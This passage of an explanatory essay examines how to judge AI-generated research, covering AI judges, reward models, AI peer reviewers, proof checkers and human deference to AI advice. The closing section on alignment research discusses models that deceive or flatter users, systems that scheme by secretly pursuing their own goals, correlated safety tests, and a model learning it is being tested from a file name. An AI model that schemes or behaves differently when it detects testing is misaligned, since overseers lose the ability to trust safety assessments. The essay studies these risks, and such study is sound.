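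Software maintainers have the same problem with reports of security flaws. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended the project's cash rewards for such reports after a flood of worthless ones, many written with AI, though people could still report flaws. Removing the reward discourages people who send reports hoping for payment, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look for real flaws.

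A deposit, returned if the work proves sound, would discourage careless senders without taking the reward away from careful ones. It would also exclude people who can't afford it. First Proof raises the concern that the cost of computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics, and a deposit would add to that barrier.

Governments could pay for testing instead. Google DeepMind wants them to invest in experimental facilities and automated laboratories, and cites $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a national network. The company also funds some independent scientists to test ideas from its agents. Public funding is reasonable where the public will benefit from the discoveries, but it would also spare companies the cost of testing what their products generate.

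For the largest releases of proofs, finding referees may be harder than paying them. If refereeing each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took as long as refereeing a First Proof solution, the work would take about 7,700 hours and cost some $360,000 at the ideation study's rate. The true figure would be several times higher, since some manuscripts run to 200 pages and the human solutions to First Proof's problems run to at most 12. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would still have to find specialists in dozens of subjects who were willing to put aside their own research to read the manuscripts.

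## Can AI judges replace the experts or help them?

A language model can score a thousand hypotheses for far less than human reviewers would charge, so even a mediocre AI judge might be worth using as a first filter. Bao and colleagues tested several AI judges on hypotheses from the Chicago survey, which scientists had already rated.

### Scoring hypotheses

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. They used the same rubric and nine-point scale as the scientists. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The web-searching judge matched the ratings most closely. Agreement usually improved when the prompt included a scientist's own ideas and asked the model to answer as that scientist, though not significantly for the web-searching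 judge. All three models date from 2025, so judges built on current models may do better.

Noise in the scientists' ratings could explain some of the weak correlation. If a single rating of a hypothesis is as unreliable as a single novelty rating in the 2024 ideation study (reliability about 0.23), even a judge that always gave the average view of a huge panel would correlate with individual ratings at only √0.23, or about 0.48. A correlation of 0.35 would be respectable by comparison.

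The AI judges also placed almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Noise can't explain this difference. When Bao and colleagues explicitly encouraged the judges to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their scores rose by only 0.33 points. A laboratory that tested every idea an AI judge scored above the midpoint would test nearly all of them.

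Crowded scores produce many near-ties, though they could still rank ideas correctly. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and checked whether each judge scored the scientist's favourite higher. The web-searching judge did so for 43% of pairs on novelty and 41% on feasibility. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because a tie counts as a failure. When asked directly which of two hypotheses was better, LLM judges matched the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

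The judges also scored hypotheses from the scientists' own papers, and rated the AI hypotheses as more novel. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, and Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues say that no expert evidence in their study supports this preference, but the study can't refute it either, because the scientists rated only AI hypotheses. Blind reviewers in the 2024 ideation study also found the AI ideas more novel, but by only 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. So the judges may be right that the AI hypotheses are more novel, but Gemini's gap of 2.3 points looks much too large. If human and AI ideas competed for the same places, a judge with that gap would choose mostly AI ideas.

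### Training a judge on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues got better results by training a reward model on the survey ratings. The model gives each hypothesis a score $s$, and the *Bradley–Terry formula* turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the model over many pairs to make the scientists' choices more probable under the formula. Bao and colleagues added a margin, so that the preferred hypothesis's score had to lead by more if the scientist had rated the pair 8 and 2 than if the ratings were 6 and 5.

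They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and tested the resulting model on pairs that were not in its training data. The table shows how often each judge picked the scientist's favourite.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general-purpose reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
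| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis | 43% | 41% | 55% |

This is a clear improvement over judges without such training. It also shows that scientists share some taste, since a model can't learn to predict purely personal preferences.

Bao and colleagues go further and say that their reward models exceed agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61.0%. That figure comes from 26,731 conference submissions, which are full papers rather than short hypotheses. It is also affected by differences in how strictly reviewers score. For a pair of papers, the researchers checked, for example, whether the scores from the two first-listed reviewers favoured the same paper as the scores from the two second-listed reviewers. The first-listed reviewers of two papers are usually different people, so a paper can come out ahead because its reviewer was more generous. The reward model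 had to predict the choice of a single scientist who had rated both hypotheses, and that scientist's strictness affects both ratings equally. A fair benchmark would measure how often a second scientist, judging the same pairs of hypotheses, agrees with the first, and this might well be higher than 61%.

Even if the reward model did beat a fair benchmark, it wouldn't have to be better than scientists at recognising good ideas. Suppose each reviewer independently picks the majority's favourite with probability $q$. Two reviewers agree if both pick it or both miss it, which happens with probability

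$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two reviewers agree 61% of the time, $q$ is about 0.73. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match a single reviewer 73% of the time, well above the 61% for a second reviewer. It would score higher because it had learned the reviewers' average taste without any one person's quirks, but the majority could still be wrong about which hypotheses are true.

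### Criticising papers

An expert can argue with a criticism more easily than with a score, because a criticism refers to something in the paper. Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' official reviews. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each AI reviewer could read the supplementary files and code, search the web, and make up to five criticisms per paper.

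A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct. The scientist then rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2. For those with at least some significance, the scientist also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

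| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms mattered more on average. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models' scores don't differ significantly from the top-rated human's.

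The limit of five criticisms probably raised the AI reviewers' averages, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the AI. It made the AI reviewers choose their most important points, while human reviewers could list as many as they liked, including typos. Scientists gave the top mark on all three measures 544 times to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 times to criticisms by GPT-5.2. So the top-rated humans still supplied about twice as much useful criticism, along with more that was less useful.

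Human and AI reviewers each missed many criticisms that the other raised. The three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and 59% of those that were good on all three measures. The human reviewers did not raise 26% of the AI criticisms, and 82% of these were correct. The AI reviewers also repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers, both criticisms made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would, even if it comes from another company.

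The scientists' comments explain some of these differences. They complained most often that the AI ignored what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis, although the collaborations at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such material internally and nobody expects them to release it. AI reviewers also overlooked things that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution study for failing to correct a known bias in its data, but the study included a correction procedure with an equation. The AI was better at tedious checks. GPT-5.2 read the code submitted with a physics paper and found that the text described the central method ambiguously. The scientist who rated this criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

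The journals had published all 82 papers. The study therefore shows that AI reviewers can find faults in good papers, but it does not show that they would recognise a paper that deserved rejection, which a filter must do.

### Agreement as the test of a judge

Kim and colleagues tried replacing the scientists who had rated the criticisms with AI models, so that evaluating each new AI reviewer wouldn't take another 469 hours of expert time. They tested the models on 908 criticisms, each rated by two scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while the scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time.

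Agreeing with the scientists about as often as they agree with each other is poor evidence that an AI model can tell a wrong criticism from a right one, because the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct. The published agreement and kappa imply that they accepted about 89% of them. A program that called every criticism correct without reading it would therefore agree with the scientists about 89% of the time, more often than either Claude or a second scientist. On whether the evidence was sufficient, the same program would agree about 93% of the time, compared with 85.6% for Claude and 88.0% for a second scientist. The ratings of significance were less one-sided, and on those Claude agreed with the scientists 56.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% between scientists.

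Better statistics would expose an AI judge that accepts everything, but researchers would still measure accuracy by agreement with experts, who disagree with one another. A judge that recognised good ideas better than the experts would lose marks whenever it contradicted their mistakes, while a judge that shared those mistakes would score well. For example, a reward model trained on the AI specialists' forecasts would probably learn their bias towards mathematically complex methods, and then look accurate when researchers tested it on more of the specialists' forecasts.

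Consistency can't reveal a shared error either, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Bao and colleagues warn that an AI judge may agree with the model that generated an idea only because both learned the same assumptions from similar data.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by testing AI judges against evidence more reliable than opinion. The model that beat the AI specialists' forecasts had learned from actual results. In mathematics, researchers can test a judge on errors that referees have already found and explained.

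### Finding errors in proofs

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the First Proof referee reports for such a test in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They started with the 39 solutions in the second batch, excluded one system whose proofs had many errors each, and kept only solutions that all the referees considered either seriously flawed or essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, with 24 distinct errors.

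GPT-5.5 first read each proof and listed its errors. It found 54% of the errors that the referees had found, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. In a more elaborate method, a language model rewrote each proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checked each module separately, assuming that any earlier modules it relied on were correct, and a final step combined the reports. This method found 66% of the errors that the referees had found, and 77% of the errors it reported were real.

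An example from a mathematical olympiad shows why the modules help. One proof first established that a certain set can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later step treated this as meaning that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. The error is easy to miss in a long proof but obvious when the earlier result and the later step are side by side.

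The difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors, so it could be due to chance. Stronger evidence is that the modular method also did better on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Both methods used a smaller model for those papers, and both missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts.

Repeating the simple check on the First Proof solutions found hardly any new errors, while repeating the modular check raised the share of errors it found from 66% to 71%. The simple check mostly missed the same errors each time, so its consistent results were not evidence that a proof was sound.

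The test uses the referees' reports as its answer key, so if a program found a real error that every referee had missed, it would count as a false alarm. The test also relied on GPT-5.5 to compile the list of errors from the reports and decide whether the programs' findings matched it. The sample included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often these programs would reject sound work.

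A program that finds two-thirds of the errors is too unreliable to accept proofs by itself, but it could save referees a lot of time. It marks a passage and describes the error, which a referee can often confirm quickly. An author could also run it before submitting.

### When advice helps and when people defer

An AI judge that isn't good enough to decide may still be good enough to advise. Suppose its advice is right a share $r$ of the time. People who see it decide correctly with probability $u$ when the advice is right and $w$ when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is

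$$ru + (1-r)w$$

More persuasive advice usually raises people's accuracy when the advice is right ($u$) and lowers it when the advice is wrong ($w$). If the advice is right 80% of the time, a fall of 20 points in $w$ cancels a rise of 5 points in $u$. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had responded correctly to students, with help from an AI system that was right about 80% of the time. In most conditions, they were less accurate than the AI alone. Novices followed the advice more than experts did, which improved their accuracy overall but also made them repeat more of the AI's mistakes.

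The experiment closest to filtering research ideas is a field study at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. They decided whether each proposal met five criteria, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes. Some screeners had no help, some saw GPT-4's recommendation on whether to pass the proposal, and others also saw the reasons it gave.

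| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Proposals passed although GPT-4 had rejected them on subjective grounds | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-4 was harsher than the screeners and recommended passing only 20 of the 48 proposals, so following its advice meant rejecting more proposals. Its reasons made little difference when it rejected a proposal on factual grounds, but they had a clear effect on matters of opinion, where the screeners had the least to check them against. The experts were influenced about as much as the other volunteers.

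Lane and colleagues also had outside judges rate the proposals. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation chose better proposals than those who also saw its reasons or those who had no AI. The published accounts differ slightly. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both groups with AI did better than the group without it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which cites a newer version, reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. In all the accounts, the reasons made people follow the recommendations more without improving their choices.

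The screeners who saw reasons were the strictest of the three groups. The quality of the proposals they accepted didn't rise, as it should have if their extra rejections had been mostly weak proposals, so they probably rejected some good ones too. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* also reports that screeners turned down promising innovations. However, the experiment used an old model, and the short time limit may have encouraged people to defer to the AI. The outside judges' ratings are also opinions, and nobody yet knows which projects will work.

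Other experiments have found little benefit from written explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on AI predictions somewhat more, but their decisions were about as accurate as when they saw only the predictions. In a *Nature Medicine* study described by DHInsights (2026), family doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions from pictures, and explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

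Explanations seem to help when people can check them quickly. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations linking a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis steps behind them. In one experiment, people found correct claims more believable with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they found incorrect claims less believable with the citations than with either no explanation or the computer code. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading exercise in which checking the AI's explanation took as much work as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer.

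This would explain the results at MIT Solve. A paragraph about why a proposal lacks promise is as hard to verify as the proposal itself, but it takes only a few minutes to check a link to a paper reporting an earlier attempt at the idea, or a pointer to a faulty step in a proof.

The program ScholarEval searches the literature for evidence for and against each method in a research proposal, which gives experts help they can check. In *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) had 18 experts compare it with OpenAI's deep research tool, and the experts found ScholarEval more useful. It also covered more of the points that human reviewers had made about 117 research ideas. These results are encouraging, but people can find advice useful without making better decisions, as the screeners at MIT Solve did when they followed GPT-4's reasons.

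The order in which experts and AI weigh in may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that making people think about a problem before they rely on the AI can reduce blind acceptance of wrong advice. *Innovating with Generative AI* proposes having an AI model write the strongest possible case for each idea before the experts score it, because reviewers tend to dwell on the risks. This might save some surprising ideas from rejection, but it might also get bad ideas accepted, since GPT-4's reasons swayed the screeners whether or not those reasons improved their choices.

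Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that as AI errors become rarer, organisations have to pay people more to keep looking for them. An expert who checks 200 verdicts will find 20 errors if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only one if it is wrong 0.5% of the time, and most people will then read the last hundred verdicts less carefully than the first.

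### Research on AI alignment

The argument over using AI to help experts judge research is sharpest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI agents already do some of this research. If people misjudge it, they could release a dangerous system believing it is safe.

Supporters of automation would start with work that people can check, such as code and experiments. Each generation of AI agents would then help assess an only slightly more capable successor, and people would hand over more of the research as the agents proved reliable. If a judgement was too hard for the experts, AI could break it into easier ones.

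There is evidence that research can do without expert judges when a problem has a clear test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct known faults in other models, such as deception or flattering the user. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Benchmarks chosen in advance decided the result, so no expert had to judge which method looked more promising. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The comparison was uneven, however, because each researcher had at most eight hours and one attempt to develop an idea, while the agents were represented by their best methods. It also covered only faults that researchers understood well enough to measure.

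Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important judgements have no such test. They consider a research programme that has to estimate the probability that a new system is *scheming*, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Researchers can't safely find out by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about behaviour that matters.

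They also have to combine the results, which is difficult when the tests share assumptions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming. A safe system passes every test, and a scheming one passes any given test 30% of the time. If the system passes five independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3^5}{0.2 \times 0.3^5 + 0.8} \approx 0.06\%$$

But if the five tests rest on the same assumption and always give the same result, passing all five is no more informative than passing one. The chance is then 0.06/0.86, or about 7%, more than a hundred times as high. An expert could check each test, find nothing wrong, and still reach a badly wrong conclusion.

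Human researchers can make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training will tend to repeat one another's errors, and they can produce more research than anyone can read, or arguments that nobody can follow. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such errors, but here they might be exposed only after a dangerous system has been released.

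Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing kinds of AI help will solve this. *Debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right, could expose a flaw in one experiment, but the researchers see no good way for it to handle the combination of correlated evidence. The proof checker can work module by module because a theorem is true if every module of its proof is valid and the modules fit together. A safety assessment gives no such guarantee, because all its experiments can be sound and still share a false assumption.

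This is a convincing argument that approval of the underlying research by experts, with or without AI help, isn't a good enough reason to release a powerful system. It is less convincing as an argument that AI-generated research will be worse than human research, since people who study alignment without AI face the same two judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect AI's errors to be harder to spot, but they haven't measured the difference.

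Researchers could partly measure how much AI helps experts catch errors in alignment research by planting errors in finished studies, including a false assumption shared by several experiments. They could then count how many of the errors experts find with and without AI help. If AI help made little difference to these human-invented errors, there would be no reason to trust it with stranger ones. Even a large difference wouldn't show that it helps with stranger errors, since the test wouldn't include any.
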